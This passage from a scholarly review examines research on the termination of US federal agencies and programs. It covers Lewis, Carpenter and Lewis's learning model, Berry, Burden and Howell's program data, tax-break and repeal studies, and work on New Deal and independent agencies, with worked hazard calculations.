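Lewis argues that agencies the president has less influence over last longer because their policies stay closer to the views of the middle member of Congress, which gives Congress less reason to close them. He points out that fixed terms and party limits do not make an agency harder to abolish, yet agencies with these features lasted longer. This is reasonable evidence, but he had to assume that protected agencies' policies are closer to Congress's views, because no measure of policy covers so many agencies. Congress may also give the most protection to agencies it already values. Lewis tried to rule this out by controlling for an agency's type of work and for divided government at its founding,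 and the results held.

This kind of protection does not stop Congress from closing an agency. The Office of Technology Assessment belonged to the legislative branch and was outside the president's budget review, but Congress closed it in 1995.

### Closures or reorganizations?

The work of the agencies counted in the 59% usually continued elsewhere, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they were terminated in the ordinary sense. For example, the Area Redevelopment Administration in the Commerce Department ended on August 31, 1965, and the Economic Development Administration took over its functions the next day.

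A single activity can account for several terminations. According to the United States Government Manual, the Commerce Department abolished its Business and Defense Services Administration in 1970 and gave the functions to a Bureau of Domestic Commerce. In 1972 the functions moved to a Domestic and International Business Administration, which the department terminated in 1977 and replaced with an Industry and Trade Administration. If Lewis coded all of these as agencies, he counted three terminations for the same activity in just over seven years.

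Lewis's estimates also suggest that many terminations had little to do with hostility. Agencies were at higher risk of termination in wartime and when their own party controlled both branches, though neither condition obviously strengthens an agency's enemies. A president with a friendly Congress can reorganize the government more easily, including by merging agencies he supports.

Some cases give some support to Lewis's answer that structure shapes policy. In 1953 Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson ended the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and moved its functions to other parts of his department. The bureau's cotton price forecasts had annoyed members of Congress, and a community survey it conducted in Mississippi had annoyed southern conservatives because it touched on race. Its economists' tasks remained on paper, without the organization that had produced the unwelcome work.

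Lewis also argues that friendly and hostile terminations should count alike for his purposes. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration in 1973, it eliminated four narcotics agencies. Supporters of tougher enforcement got a replacement they liked better, while those who wanted less enforcement lost the arrangement they had earlier agreed to. Either way, the original design had not lasted, which is what matters to a legislator who hopes to protect a compromise by building it into an agency. But the four terminations don't show that the government can give up policing narcotics, because it was expanding that work at the time.

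## The age at which agencies are most often terminated

Lewis's count of agencies created from 1946 to 1997 did not show at what age agencies are most likely to be terminated, and he made different assumptions in different works. In a 2000 conference paper he assumed that the risk of termination rises and then falls as an agency ages, in his 2002 article he took no position, and in a 2003 book he assumed that the risk only falls. In 2004 he and Daniel Carpenter, who had found that the risk was uneven among Kaufman's older agencies, returned to the postwar data with a theory of how the risk should change with age.

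### Three possible curves

According to the durability hypothesis of Downs and Lowi, an agency's risk of termination only falls as it ages, because it gains allies. Theories of agency design suggest the opposite. In Lewis's summary, Terry Moe argued that a coalition in power tries to lock in its policies because interest groups put less value on gains they expect to lose soon. If the coalition does this well, its agency is safest when it opens, and the risk of termination only rises as the founders lose office.

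Carpenter and Lewis point out that these two ideas conflict. If founders are determined to protect their agencies, it is hard to see why new agencies should be the most fragile. They propose a third curve, in which the hazard starts low, rises to a single peak and then falls. They argue that politicians close an agency only after learning something about it, which takes time.

### Learning from rare failures

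In their model, a single politician stands in for the whole legislature and creates an agency without knowing how well it will work. The agency fails when it botches a task that both it and the politician wanted done. It defects when it acts against the politician's wishes, which happens more often the further its preferences are from the politician's. The politician knows how often the average agency fails or defects, but has to learn how often this one does.

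Failures and defections occur at random, at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Politicians observe few of either. News organizations seldom report that an agency did its job, and voters seldom contact their representative to praise one. An agency can't offset a disaster with an extraordinary success, because at best it delivers what the law promised.

Suppose half of all new agencies have a public failure once every ten years on average, and the other half once every two years. A politician starts with even odds that a new agency is the failure-prone kind. If it has one failure in its first year, that probability rises to 77%. If it has none in its first five years, the probability falls to 12%. It takes about four years without a failure to offset the effect of one failure on the odds.

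Carpenter and Lewis express the decision as a running total. The politician adds up the losses that the agency has caused by age *t*, written Z(t), and subtracts what an average agency would have caused by then:

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Here λ is the average agency's loss per year. Suppose λ is 1 and the politician will close the agency once S passes 5. A failure with a loss of 3 at the end of the first year brings S to 2. Another loss of 3 at the end of the third year brings S to 3, which is the total loss of 6 minus three years of average losses. A loss of 4 a year later brings S to 6, and the politician closes the agency. Without that last failure, S would have returned to zero by the end of year six. An agency that has gone twenty years without a failure has an S of −20, so only a very large failure, or several in quick succession, would lead the politician to close it.

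Some agencies never reach the threshold. If an agency causes losses of 0.5 a year on average, its total tends to fall by half a unit every year, and a run of bad luck becomes less likely each year to push it over the threshold. The total for a worse-than-average agency tends to rise, so it eventually crosses the threshold.

The threshold, g\*, is higher than the cost of closing the agency:

g\* = C + α / [p(λp − α)]

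C is the cost of closing, α is the agency's combined rate of failures and defections, and p is larger when each failure or defection costs less. The second term is positive under the model's assumptions and represents the value of waiting for more information before doing something hard to reverse.

A simpler example shows where this value comes from. Suppose closing an agency costs 10, keeping a bad one costs 16 over the rest of its life, and keeping a good one costs nothing. The politician thinks there is an 80% chance that the agency is bad. Closing it now saves 12.8 on average, or 2.8 after subtracting the cost of closing. But suppose a year-long inquiry could show whether the agency is bad, and a bad agency would impose 1 of its 16 units of cost during that year. The politician would then close only a bad agency, and the expected gain would be 0.8 × (16 − 1 − 10), or 4. Waiting is better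 than closing now, even though closing now is better than never closing. If the politician could reopen a good agency for free, there would be much less reason to wait.

The formula describes learning imperfectly, because it includes α, which the politician is supposed not to know. It also sets a higher threshold for an agency that fails more often. The argument for delay does not depend on these details, but it is hard to read g\* as a rule a politician could follow.

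The predicted curve follows from the running total. Few agencies cause large losses immediately, so the hazard starts low. It rises as bad agencies cross the threshold, then falls as they disappear and the survivors build up good records. Carpenter and Lewis state that the hazard starts at exactly zero, but under their assumptions a single failure can cause a large enough loss to cross the threshold on the first day. The rise also requires a threshold well above the loss from a typical failure. If one ordinary failure were enough to close an agency, the model would produce the falling curve that Downs and Lowi expected.

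### The test on 398 agencies

Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on Lewis's updated data, after removing two courts and the agencies that Congress or the president had explicitly created as temporary. Of the 398 agencies left, 227 (57%) had ended by the end of 1997. They list a median survival time of 12 years.

Without adjusting for other conditions, an agency's risk of termination started above zero, peaked at about five years and then declined unevenly. There was a second bump at 28 years, but few agencies in the data had reached that age, so a handful of closures could have produced it.

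They then fitted a log-logistic model, a standard formula for lifespans with a shape parameter, σ. The hazard only falls if σ is 1 or more, and rises and then falls if σ is below 1. The estimate was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which counts against Downs and Lowi. No value of σ produces a steadily rising hazard, so this model can't test for one. They therefore also fitted a generalized gamma model, which allows a constant or steadily rising hazard as well, and the results counted against both.

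The evidence for an early rise is weaker when Carpenter and Lewis estimate a separate risk for each of an agency's first twenty years, which assumes less about how risk changes with age. They found that the odds of termination in year five were about twice those in year one, and they treat the two as statistically different. But their test statistic is 2.71, below the 3.84 required by the usual 5% standard. A difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two years were equally risky.

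The risk of termination was about as high in year two as in year five, so it may stop rising after the first year or so. Learning may not be the cause of the rise, since a Congress that immediately regretted creating an agency would still need time to pass another law. Year five was clearly riskier than years 9, 10, 13, 14 and 16, but not clearly riskier than years 12, 18 or 19. The article's abstract puts the peak at five years, while its conclusion puts it at twelve. The data support a period of higher risk somewhere in the first dozen years better than a peak in any particular year.

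### An illustrative survival curve

The listed median and the shape parameter are enough to draw a rough log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/12)^(1/0.74)]

S(t) is the share of agencies that still exist at age *t*. The table also shows the curve with a median of 18 years, which is about what Lewis's overall termination rate implies.

| Age in years | Still existing, median 12 | Yearly hazard, median 12 | Still existing, median 18 | Yearly hazard, median 18 |
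|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 97% | 4.5% | 98% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 77% | 6.3% | 85% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 56% | 5.9% | 69% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 33% | 4.5% | 46% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 22% | 3.5% | 33% | 3.0% |

With a median lifespan of 12 years, agencies face the highest hazard of termination at about five and a half years. The hazard varies little with age, staying between 4.5% and 6.3% from the first year to the twentieth. An agency that survives its first decade is only slightly less likely to be terminated in its eleventh year than it was in its fifth.

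The 12-year median is probably too low because, like Lewis's ten-year figure, it seems to be based on counting surviving agencies' years only up to 1997. A curve with that median also implies too many terminations. The data show 227 terminations in about 6,300 yearly records, or 3.6% a year, but on the 12-year curve the yearly risk of termination stays above 3.6% until agencies are nearly thirty. With a median of 18, the risk stays much closer to 3.6% and peaks at about eight years.

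The shape parameter is also an imperfect guide to agencies in general, because it comes from a model that includes the budget, party control, war and other conditions. It describes how the risk of termination changes with age among agencies in similar circumstances, and that pattern can differ from the one for a mixed group of agencies. Carpenter and Lewis also found signs that their models overestimate the risk at young ages and underestimate it later.

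### Deficits and divided government

The learning model predicts fewer agency closures when the deficit is large, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency has short-term costs, which a government short of money is less able to cover. The government has to pay for severance, unused leave and relocation, and may have to buy off the agency's supporters with spending elsewhere. If it keeps the agency's programs, it also has to pay another agency to run them. Robert Behn, in a 1978 article of advice for officials who wanted to end a policy, told them to be willing to accept higher costs in the short term.

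The main results agree with the model. In the Cox regression, a deficit $100 billion larger (in 1995 dollars) lowers the hazard of termination by about a third. An agency's chance of surviving fifty years would be more than 15 percentage points higher under constantly tight budgets than under looser ones.

The effect is much weaker in one of the appendix models. Carpenter and Lewis added the number of agencies created each year to this model because they worried that governments with money to spend might close smaller agencies to make room for large new ones. The estimated effect of $100 billion fell from about a third to about a tenth and was no longer statistically significant. It also shrank in the two other types of model, where it was only borderline significant.

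In that appendix model, each additional agency created in a year raises the hazard for existing agencies by about 8%. Some of the apparent effect of deficits may therefore come from governments reorganizing less when money is short. The models also don't control for the decade, although the largest deficits came in the 1980s and 1990s, when politicians may well have behaved differently for other reasons.

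Unemployment has the opposite effect from deficits. Each additional percentage point raises the hazard of termination by about 21%, which Carpenter and Lewis had not expected. They suggest that high unemployment may weaken labor unions' bargaining power. Deficits and unemployment often rise together, so their effects can cancel out. By these estimates, a recession that added two points to unemployment and $100 billion to the deficit would leave the hazard almost unchanged.

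The hazard of termination was also about 65% higher under unified government than under divided government, with a 95% interval from roughly 20% to 130%. The model predicts this difference because closing an agency takes more bargaining when different parties control the presidency and Congress. The result adds little independent support to Lewis's similar finding because it comes from a reanalysis of his data.

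The result held when Carpenter and Lewis added the number of new agencies or the size of agencies' first budgets. It was no longer statistically significant when they replaced party control with the ideological distance between the president and the House. A measure of gridlock (the range of policies that no coalition has enough votes to change) had no clear effect. A shared party may help the two branches agree in ways that ideology scores don't capture, or the party measure may reflect something else about those periods.

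### The rival explanation by coalition change

A change of coalition could produce the same curve without any learning. The politicians who created an agency usually stay in power for at least a couple of years, so the agency is safe at first. Then its opponents start to win elections, and the hazard rises. Agencies that survive this period may build the kind of new alliances that Downs and Lowi described, and the hazard falls again.

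Carpenter and Lewis tried to rule this out by controlling for a change of party in the House, a change in the White House and a complete switch of control. The hazard of termination still rose and then fell. But party labels are a crude measure of a coalition. An agency can lose the committee chair who protected it, or the farm-state members who traded votes for it, while the same party stays in power. In their conclusion, they accept that a coalition account could predict the same pattern as their model.

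A president from the other party still raised the hazard of termination in their results, as in Lewis's. Similarly, federal programs were cut, changed or eliminated at a higher rate when control of Congress switched parties, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programs also tend to be most vulnerable in their first decade, as the political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, but either explanation could account for that.

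The two explanations could also work together. In the model, an agency's rate of defection depends on the distance between its preferences and the politician's, and the politician's preferences never change. In practice, an election can put someone with very different preferences in charge. An agency that was loyal to its founders may then look disobedient, even though its behavior has not changed.

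The age curve alone can't distinguish learning from coalition change, but the timing of closures might. Closures should follow soon after visible failures or defections if politicians are learning, even while the founding party is still in power, but cluster after elections if coalition change is the main cause, even when nothing has gone wrong. Carpenter and Lewis suggested comparing closure dates with scandals, congressional hearings and media reports, but did not do so. They also expect the hazard to peak earlier for agencies whose work is easy to observe, because politicians can judge them sooner, a difference that coalition change doesn't obviously explain.

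## Federal domestic programs from 1971 to 2003

Carpenter and Lewis had data only on agencies, so they could not tell whether politicians close agencies because they learn from failures or because a new coalition takes over. Programs allow a better test of the coalition explanation, because there are many more of them and Congress sets funding for most of them every year. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed all 2,059 domestic programs that the federal government established between 1971 and 2003 to find out whether a program was in more danger when Congress had changed a lot since enacting it.

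### Following a program through the catalog

The list of programs comes from the Catalog of Federal Domestic Assistance, a government directory for people and organizations looking for federal help. An entry might be a grant for rural clinics, a loan guarantee for small firms or free technical advice. These programs are much smaller than agencies, and a large department can run hundreds. The catalog excludes defense and foreign programs, so the results do not cover weapons development or foreign aid. It also excludes work with no outside recipient, such as collecting taxes.

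Each program in the catalog has a five-digit number, and the first two digits identify the agency in charge. The number can change while the program stays the same. Head Start, a preschool program created in 1965, was 13.600 in older editions and 93.600 in later ones. A count based only on missing numbers would wrongly record Head Start as terminated and an identical program as new. Berry and colleagues avoided this error by tracing each program through renumbering, mergers and transfers between agencies.

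The study counted a program as dead only if it ended without continuing in another form. A program that did continue in another form was counted as mutated. General revenue sharing, which Congress began in 1972, gave state and local governments money to spend largely as they liked. Congress dropped the states' share in 1980 and the rest in 1986 without replacing the program, so it counted as dead. In 1973 Congress created grants for regional emergency medical services. These counted as mutated because in 1981 Congress folded them into a block grant, a single sum that each state could divide among several health purposes, including rat control and water fluoridation.

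The rule can miss activities that stop after a merger. From 1982, for example, a state could spend its block grant on rat control and none of it on ambulances, and the federal record would still show only a consolidation. The count of program deaths therefore probably understates how often federal funding for a particular purpose ended.

Unlike Kaufman's two lists, however, the data include programs that both began and ended during the study period.

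### Five mutations for every death

Berry and colleagues counted 1,056 mutations and 197 deaths, more than five mutations for every death. The deaths amount to 9.6% of the 2,059 programs, many of which had been at risk for only a few years.

In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4–5% chance of mutating or dying and about a 1% chance of dying. Patashnik also cited these figures in his interview with the Niskanen Center. Within twenty years, 15% of programs had died. The yearly death rate is about a quarter of the termination rate among Lewis's agencies, although Lewis counted many reorganizations as terminations.

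These figures are too imprecise to show whether a program's risk of ending falls with age. At a steady 1% a year, about 18% of programs would end within twenty years, slightly more than the reported 15%. If the risk was exactly 1% in the first decade, it must have fallen to about 0.6% in the second. But "about 1%" could be a rounded 0.8%, and a steady 0.8% would produce the reported 15%.

### Will every program change within twenty years?

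Berry and colleagues state that every program can be expected to mutate or die within twenty years. At their yearly rates, only about 60% would. The table shows the cumulative share of programs that would mutate or die at a constant chance of 4% or 5% a year, alongside the total from simply adding 5% for each year.

| Years since enactment | Mutated or dead at 4% a year | Mutated or dead at 5% a year | Sum of the yearly 5% |
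|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 34% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 56% | 64% | 100% |
| 30 | 71% | 79% | 150% |

As with the 100 hypothetical agencies, adding up the yearly chances gives too high a share. Statisticians call the sum the cumulative hazard, H. For a risk that runs continuously, the share of programs with no event is:

S = e^(−H)

When H reaches 1, S is e^(−1), or about 37%, so 63% of programs have mutated or died.

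A cumulative hazard (H) of 1 has a meaning close to the claim. If programs could only mutate, and each faced the same risk again after every mutation, they would have averaged one mutation each by the time H reached 1. But about 37% would not have mutated at all, 37% would have mutated once and 26% more than once.

The 1,056 mutations and 197 deaths add up to 61% of the 2,059 programs. This is close to the 60% estimate partly by coincidence, because the programs started in different years and few could be followed for a full twenty years. The estimate also assumes that the risk from the first ten years continues through the next ten. If the risk falls, more than 40% of programs will reach their twentieth year unchanged.

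### When the enacting party loses seats

Lewis recorded whether the House majority or the presidency had passed to the other party since an agency's founding. Berry and colleagues used a finer measure, the change in the enacting party's share of seats in Congress. A party can lose many seats and still keep its majority, as often happened in the years they studied. Democrats controlled the House from 1955 until January 1995.

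For example, Democrats held 67% of House seats in 1977, about 56% in 1981 and 47% in 1995. For a program enacted in 1977, Lewis's measure shows no change in the House until 1995, while the seat-change measure shows that the enacting party had lost 11 percentage points by 1981 and 20 by 1995.

Programs were more likely to mutate, die or lose funding when the partisan makeup of Congress had changed substantially since their enactment. *Matters of Life and Death* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2007), an earlier version of the study, covered only discretionary programs, which depend on annual funding decisions. It found that programs had shorter lives when the enacting coalition lost seats and longer lives when it gained them, as a coalition explanation predicts. If any large change in Congress were disruptive, gains should also have shortened programs' lives.

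The 2007 version derives this prediction from a theory about how legislators share out federal benefits. Political scientists use "universalism" for bills that include something for almost every member, so that nobody has to fear being left out. But the members who benefit are those in office when the bill passes. As others replace them, a program can lose votes even if it works as it did before.

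According to the University of Chicago, program terminations rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration, just after Republicans had won the Senate and gained more than thirty House seats. Democrats still had a majority in the House, but some conservative Democrats voted with the Republicans for the 1981 budget cuts. The coalition behind federal programs had therefore shrunk by more than the change in seats. Seat share measures a coalition better than control of a chamber does, but it still treats all members of a party alike.

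The causes are also hard to separate in that year, because a new president was pressing for large cuts and a recession was beginning. One spike in terminations isn't enough to determine how much of the effect came from the seats that changed hands.

Kasdin and McCann (2022), in *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, directly tested whether poor performance leads to termination. They surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff, then analyzed budget data and scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool. The White House budget office used this questionnaire under George W. Bush to rate programs on their management and results. The president's budget request and changes in party control of Congress affected terminations, but the ratings did not seem to.

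This favors the coalition explanation over the learning explanation, at least if learning means learning from formal evaluations. Politicians could still learn from scandals or constituents' complaints. The ratings may also have had a hard-to-detect indirect effect, because the office that rated the programs also prepared the president's budget request. If officials recommended closing programs partly because of low scores, some of the request's apparent influence would be due to the ratings.

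### Large programs and budget cuts

Programs that started with larger budgets were less likely to be terminated. A large program usually has more recipients, in more congressional districts, who would notice if it ended. But Congress may also give larger initial budgets to programs it already values. The initial budget would then partly reflect support, and giving more money to a program with little support would protect it less than this pattern suggests.

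Lewis found no clear effect of an agency's first budget. The results for programs and agencies could differ because a program's money goes to outside recipients, who can lobby for it, whereas some agencies spend most of their budgets on their own staff and operations. They could also differ because many terminations in Lewis's data were reorganizations, which posed little threat to the recipients.

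Even large programs can be terminated. General revenue sharing paid out several billion dollars a year and reached local governments all over the country, but Congress ended it over mayors' objections when it was looking for ways to reduce the deficit.

A Congress that dislikes a program can also cut its funding without ending it, and counts of terminated programs leave out these cuts. Berry and colleagues treat budget cuts as a third possible outcome, alongside mutation and death, and found that changes in the partisan makeup of Congress also strongly influenced program size.

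Cuts appeal to politicians who are unsure whether a program is worth keeping, because they save money immediately and Congress can reverse them in the next budget without re-establishing the program. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians delay closing an agency because closure is hard to undo, but that reason for delay is much weaker for a cut.

Congress can also shrink a program without voting for a cut, by keeping its funding flat while prices rise. American consumer prices in 2003 were about four and a half times their 1971 level, so a program that received the same number of dollars in both years had lost 78% of its purchasing power. If Congress takes away nearly all of a program's money, the program is de facto terminated, even if the catalog still lists it.

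### Why divided government had the opposite effect

Programs were more likely to be terminated under divided government, whereas Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be. If divided government only made it harder for politicians to act, both should have been less likely to be terminated.

One possible reason is that closing an agency usually takes a new law, whereas many programs have authorizations that expire after a few years, and most need new funding every year. A disagreement may therefore leave a program without the renewal it needs.

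Research on repeals supports the part of this argument about laws. Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, by the political scientist Jordan Ragusa, reports that bills to repeal a law are less likely to pass either chamber than four other types of bill. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a survival analysis in which repeals were less likely when the House and Senate were further apart. The analysis also found more repeals after voters had removed the coalition that passed the law, which matches the seat-change result for programs.

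The half about programs is weaker, because a stalemate in Congress can end a program but more often keeps it going. Congress often keeps funding a program after its authorization has expired, and when it cannot agree on a budget, it usually passes a temporary one that continues existing programs at about the same level.

Bargaining between a president and an opposing Congress may matter more. They still have to agree on a budget eventually, and each may give up some programs to protect others. A small grant scheme with few defenders is easy to concede. This would explain why large initial spending protects a program, but it is hard to test without records of the negotiations.

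The result may also be due to the years studied. Between 1971 and 2003, one party held the presidency and both chambers only from 1977 to 1980, in 1993 and 1994, for a few months in 2001, and in 2003. Most of this unified government came under Jimmy Carter and in Bill Clinton's first two years, when the Democrats who had enacted many of the programs were in charge. The years of divided government include 1981 and the Republican Congresses of the later 1990s, which set out to reduce domestic spending. The effect of divided government is therefore difficult to separate from the effect of Republicans being able to demand cuts. Lewis's data begin in 1946 and include long periods of unified Democratic government in the 1960s, so they provide a different comparison.

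The result may not hold in general because it rests on few years of unified government. Researchers could test it by applying the same definition of death to programs from the 1950s and 1960s, or from the years since 2003.

### Credit programs, laws and tax breaks

Other researchers have applied similar methods to narrower groups of programs and to the laws themselves. In a 2004 article, Kevin Corder studied federal credit programs, through which the government lends money or guarantees private loans. Kasdin (2018), in *Budgeting Rules and Program Outcomes*, cites the article alongside Berry and colleagues as evidence that program terminations are regular and predictable. A credit program can close to new borrowers decades before its last payment, because the government still has to collect existing loans or honor existing guarantees.

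Laws are harder to compare with programs, because Congress can remove part of a law and leave the rest. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) studied when Congress amended significant laws. An amendment may strengthen a law, so its results do not show how often laws were terminated. It found that laws passed by unified coalitions lasted longer without amendment than laws passed by more diverse ones, and that court decisions and political conditions after enactment also affected the chance of amendment.

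LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010) describes Ragusa's study of repeals of the landmark laws that Congress enacted from 1951 to 2006. He counted a law as repealed if Congress formally repealed at least one of its provisions. The hazard of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then declined. Divided government lowered it by 25%, which is closer to the finding for agencies than to the one for programs. The hazard was also 20% lower when the enacting party still controlled at least one chamber.

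Under Ragusa's rule, a very small change can count as a repeal. In August 2010, five months after the Affordable Care Act became law, he estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of it if Republicans won only the House. They did, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a requirement for businesses to file tax forms on suppliers they bought more than $600 of goods from. This counted as a repeal of the health care law after about thirteen months, although its main provisions had not yet taken effect. Ragusa acknowledged this limitation and noted that a law with some 1,300 provisions is more likely to lose at least one.

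Ragusa also found that laws passed under divided government were more durable, though only over a long enough period. This does not necessarily contradict Maltzman and Shipan's result, because the two studies count different events. Congress may soon want to amend awkward compromises in a law that both parties helped to write, even if neither party wants to repeal it.

Major repeals are much rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead, in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 from 1877 to 2012, or about two every three years. Converting this count to a death rate would require the number of major laws in force each year.

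Tax breaks are closer to spending programs, since a tax credit can give a company the same benefit as a grant. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt 2014) compared the two by adding federal tax breaks to the data Berry and colleagues had collected. The sample had 132 tax breaks and 1,953 other programs from 1974 to 2003.

According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Getting Rid of Tax Breaks is Not Impossible*, 32% of tax breaks ended during the study, even though many people expect them to last because they are less visible than spending and have well-organized beneficiaries. Haselswerdt's model predicts that after ten years a tax break is 4.3 times as likely to be eliminated as another program. The difference remained when he excluded the tax breaks that Congress eliminated in its large 1986 tax reform.

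He suggests that tax breaks lack defenders inside the government. A grant program pays for officials who want it to continue, whereas officials at the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service often dislike tax breaks because they reduce revenue and complicate tax collection. The number of beneficiaries also affects whether a tax break survives. Tax breaks for corporations were more vulnerable than those for individuals, and narrow ones more than those that helped large parts of the public. This fits Berry and colleagues' finding that programs with larger initial spending were less likely to be terminated.

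Kasdin reached the opposite conclusion four years later, finding that tax breaks lasted longer than both discretionary programs and mandatory ones, which receive money without an annual vote. Haselswerdt had put all spending programs in one group, but this can't easily explain the disagreement, because tax breaks that outlast both kinds should also outlast a mixture of the two.

A more likely explanation is how researchers count mutations. Congress can merge a grant program with others or move it to another agency, but a tax break has no office to move. If one researcher counts a merged grant program as dead and another counts it as alive, they can rank the two kinds of policy differently even when they study the same policies. The data of Berry and colleagues contain more than five mutations for every death, so this choice could easily reverse the result.

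## New Deal agencies, independent agencies and British executive agencies

Lewis found that US agencies lasted longer when Congress had limited the president's control over them at the start. If this holds generally, founders who expect their opponents to win office can protect an agency through their choice of legal form. Later researchers tested this on other groups of agencies. They also studied whether an agency can protect itself by changing its mission, whether it is more likely to be terminated when there are many other agencies, and whether outside allies can save it.

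### Organizations of the New Deal

Boin and colleagues tested Lewis's claim on the 63 federal organizations created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. All began in the same economic crisis, under a Democratic president and Congress, so those conditions can't explain why some lasted longer than others.

Of 63 New Deal agencies, 47 had ended by the end of 2007 and 16 (25%) still existed, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most either ended young or lasted a long time. Thirty-four had ended by age 12, 20 reached at least 50, and only nine ended in between.

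The 47 terminations in 1,854 yearly records give an average rate of 2.5% a year, but the risk fell sharply over time. Within twelve years, 34 of the 63 organizations were terminated, which implies a hazard of about 6.3% a year. Over the next six decades, the hazard for the remaining 29 was only about 1% a year.

The 34 early endings are hard to attribute to a hostile party, because they all came before Republicans next controlled Congress or the presidency. Some of these organizations had finished their work. The eight relief organizations, which dealt with the poverty and unemployment of the 1930s, lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the others. The Reagan administration promised to cut back the bureaucracy but abolished no New Deal organizations, though most of the fragile ones had already ended by then. In a model that allows for age and other conditions, a Republican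 House raised the hazard of termination about ninefold, but the 95% interval runs from just over 1 to almost 80 times.

### Protection that changes with age

In Lewis's models, each design feature had the same effect throughout an agency's life. Boin and colleagues let the effects change with age and found that two features raised the risk of termination at first but lowered it later. Organizations under a board or commission were at higher risk than those under a single head until they were about six and a half years old, and at lower risk after that. For organizations outside the existing bureaucracy, with no other office above them, the switch came at about five and a half years.

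In their fullest model, the hazard ratio for a board at age *t* is:

HR(t) = e^(3.447 − 1.851 ln t)

At age three the ratio is e^1.41, or about 4.1, so a board roughly quadrupled the risk. The table gives the ratios for both features at several ages.

| Age in years | Board or commission | Outside the existing bureaucracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
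| 20 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

These estimates are very imprecise because Boin and colleagues' fullest model estimates 20 coefficients from 47 terminations. At age one, the 95% interval for the effect of a board runs from about 1.4 to more than 700. They argue that 1,854 yearly records make their conclusions robust, but years in which no organization ended provide little information about what causes termination.

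Age also corresponds almost exactly to calendar time in this sample, because all the organizations began within four years of one another. They reached age six between 1939 and 1942, if they survived that long. In 1939 Congress gave Roosevelt the power to reorganize the executive branch, and he grouped many separate bodies under new umbrella agencies. Then the war began. The higher early risk of termination for organizations outside the bureaucracy may therefore have more to do with events in those years than with the organizations' age.

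The results for distance from the president are even less settled. When Boin and colleagues measured distance on a five-step scale, organizations farther from the president had a higher risk of termination at first and a lower risk after about 4.4 years. When they recorded only whether an organization was inside the president's executive structure, they reported the opposite pattern, with organizations outside it at lower risk at first and at higher risk after about 14 years. But the model they print for this second measure shows no clear effect at any age.

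Boin and colleagues found no clear survival benefit from creation by law, which roughly halved the hazard of termination in Lewis's data. Sunset clauses, which set an end date or a fixed budget, had no clear effect either. But only 11 organizations had one, and the estimate (a hazard ratio of 1.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.0) is compatible with Lewis's figure of 3.7 for temporary agencies. Some organizations outlived their end dates. They suggest that a sunset clause may even protect an organization for a while, because opponents see no reason to attack something that is about to expire.

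### Changing the mission

Boin and colleagues concluded that founders should design organizations to adapt, but they had not measured adaptation. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) tried to measure it for 142 independent US agencies between 1933 and 2011. Many scholars of public administration expected that an agency would keep its supporters if it adapted. But organizational ecologists, who study how populations of organizations grow and shrink, expected change to consume a lot of resources, usually come too late, and damage an organization's reputation for reliability.

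Seventy-four of the 142 agencies (52%) ended, at a rate of about 1.5% a year. This is less than half Lewis's rate, partly because the researchers required more change before counting an agency as new. Unlike Lewis, they treated the National Archives and Records Service of 1949 as a continuation of its predecessor, because it had the same head, building and staff. They recorded only eight of the 74 terminations as mergers, absorptions or replacements. The sample also includes 20 agencies from before 1933, which had already survived for some time.

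To measure adaptation, the researchers compared each agency's statement of purpose in the *United States Government Manual* with the previous year's and counted the purposes added or removed. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and 13 changed it at least 20 times. The number of additions and removals had no clear effect on survival.

The timing of a change seemed to matter a lot. A change was "proactive" if it came one or two years before Congress passed a law affecting the agency, and "reactive" if it came one or two years after. Proactive change one year ahead multiplied the hazard by 7.4 (95% interval about 3 to 17), and two years ahead by 4.1. Reactive change two years later cut the hazard to 12% of its usual level. Boin and colleagues advise agencies to wait for a clear order from Congress before changing. They suggest that unprompted change attracts political attention and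 makes people think the agency has problems.

This finding rests on few cases. The published averages and correlations imply that only about five terminations fell in the years coded as proactive. They also imply that agencies ended about as often after reactive change as in other years, so the apparent protection appears only in a model that includes several overlapping measures of timing.

The high hazard may also result from how the researchers defined proactive change. If the law that abolished an agency counted as a law affecting it, any change of mission shortly before abolition would automatically be coded as proactive. Even if the definition is sound, an agency that is already in trouble may rewrite its mission to save itself. The change would then be a result of the danger, and an agency head who avoided it would be no safer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure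 political support, and that an agency's stated mission may differ from what it does.

The results for other conditions are easier to believe. Agencies with budgets in the smallest quarter had about three times the hazard of termination of larger ones, and those with a sunset clause had about 2.7 times the hazard of those without. Lewis had found no clear effect of size, but these researchers used each agency's budget for every year, not just its first. Congress may cut an agency's budget before closing it, so a small budget can be an early step toward termination as well as a cause.

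### Crowding by other agencies

van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, used the same 142 agencies to test another idea from organizational ecology. A neighborhood can support only so many restaurants. The first few benefit from each other because they show that people want to eat there, but once there are too many, each new one makes it more likely that another will close. Government agencies don't compete for diners, but they do compete for money and political support. The theory predicts that the hazard first falls as the number of agencies grows, then rises after some limit.

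The number of independent agencies in the data ranged from 47 to 75. The researchers found the predicted U shape, with the lowest hazard at 66 agencies. The number reached 66 in 1973 and never fell below that again. Above this level, a 10% increase in the number of agencies raised the hazard by 19%.

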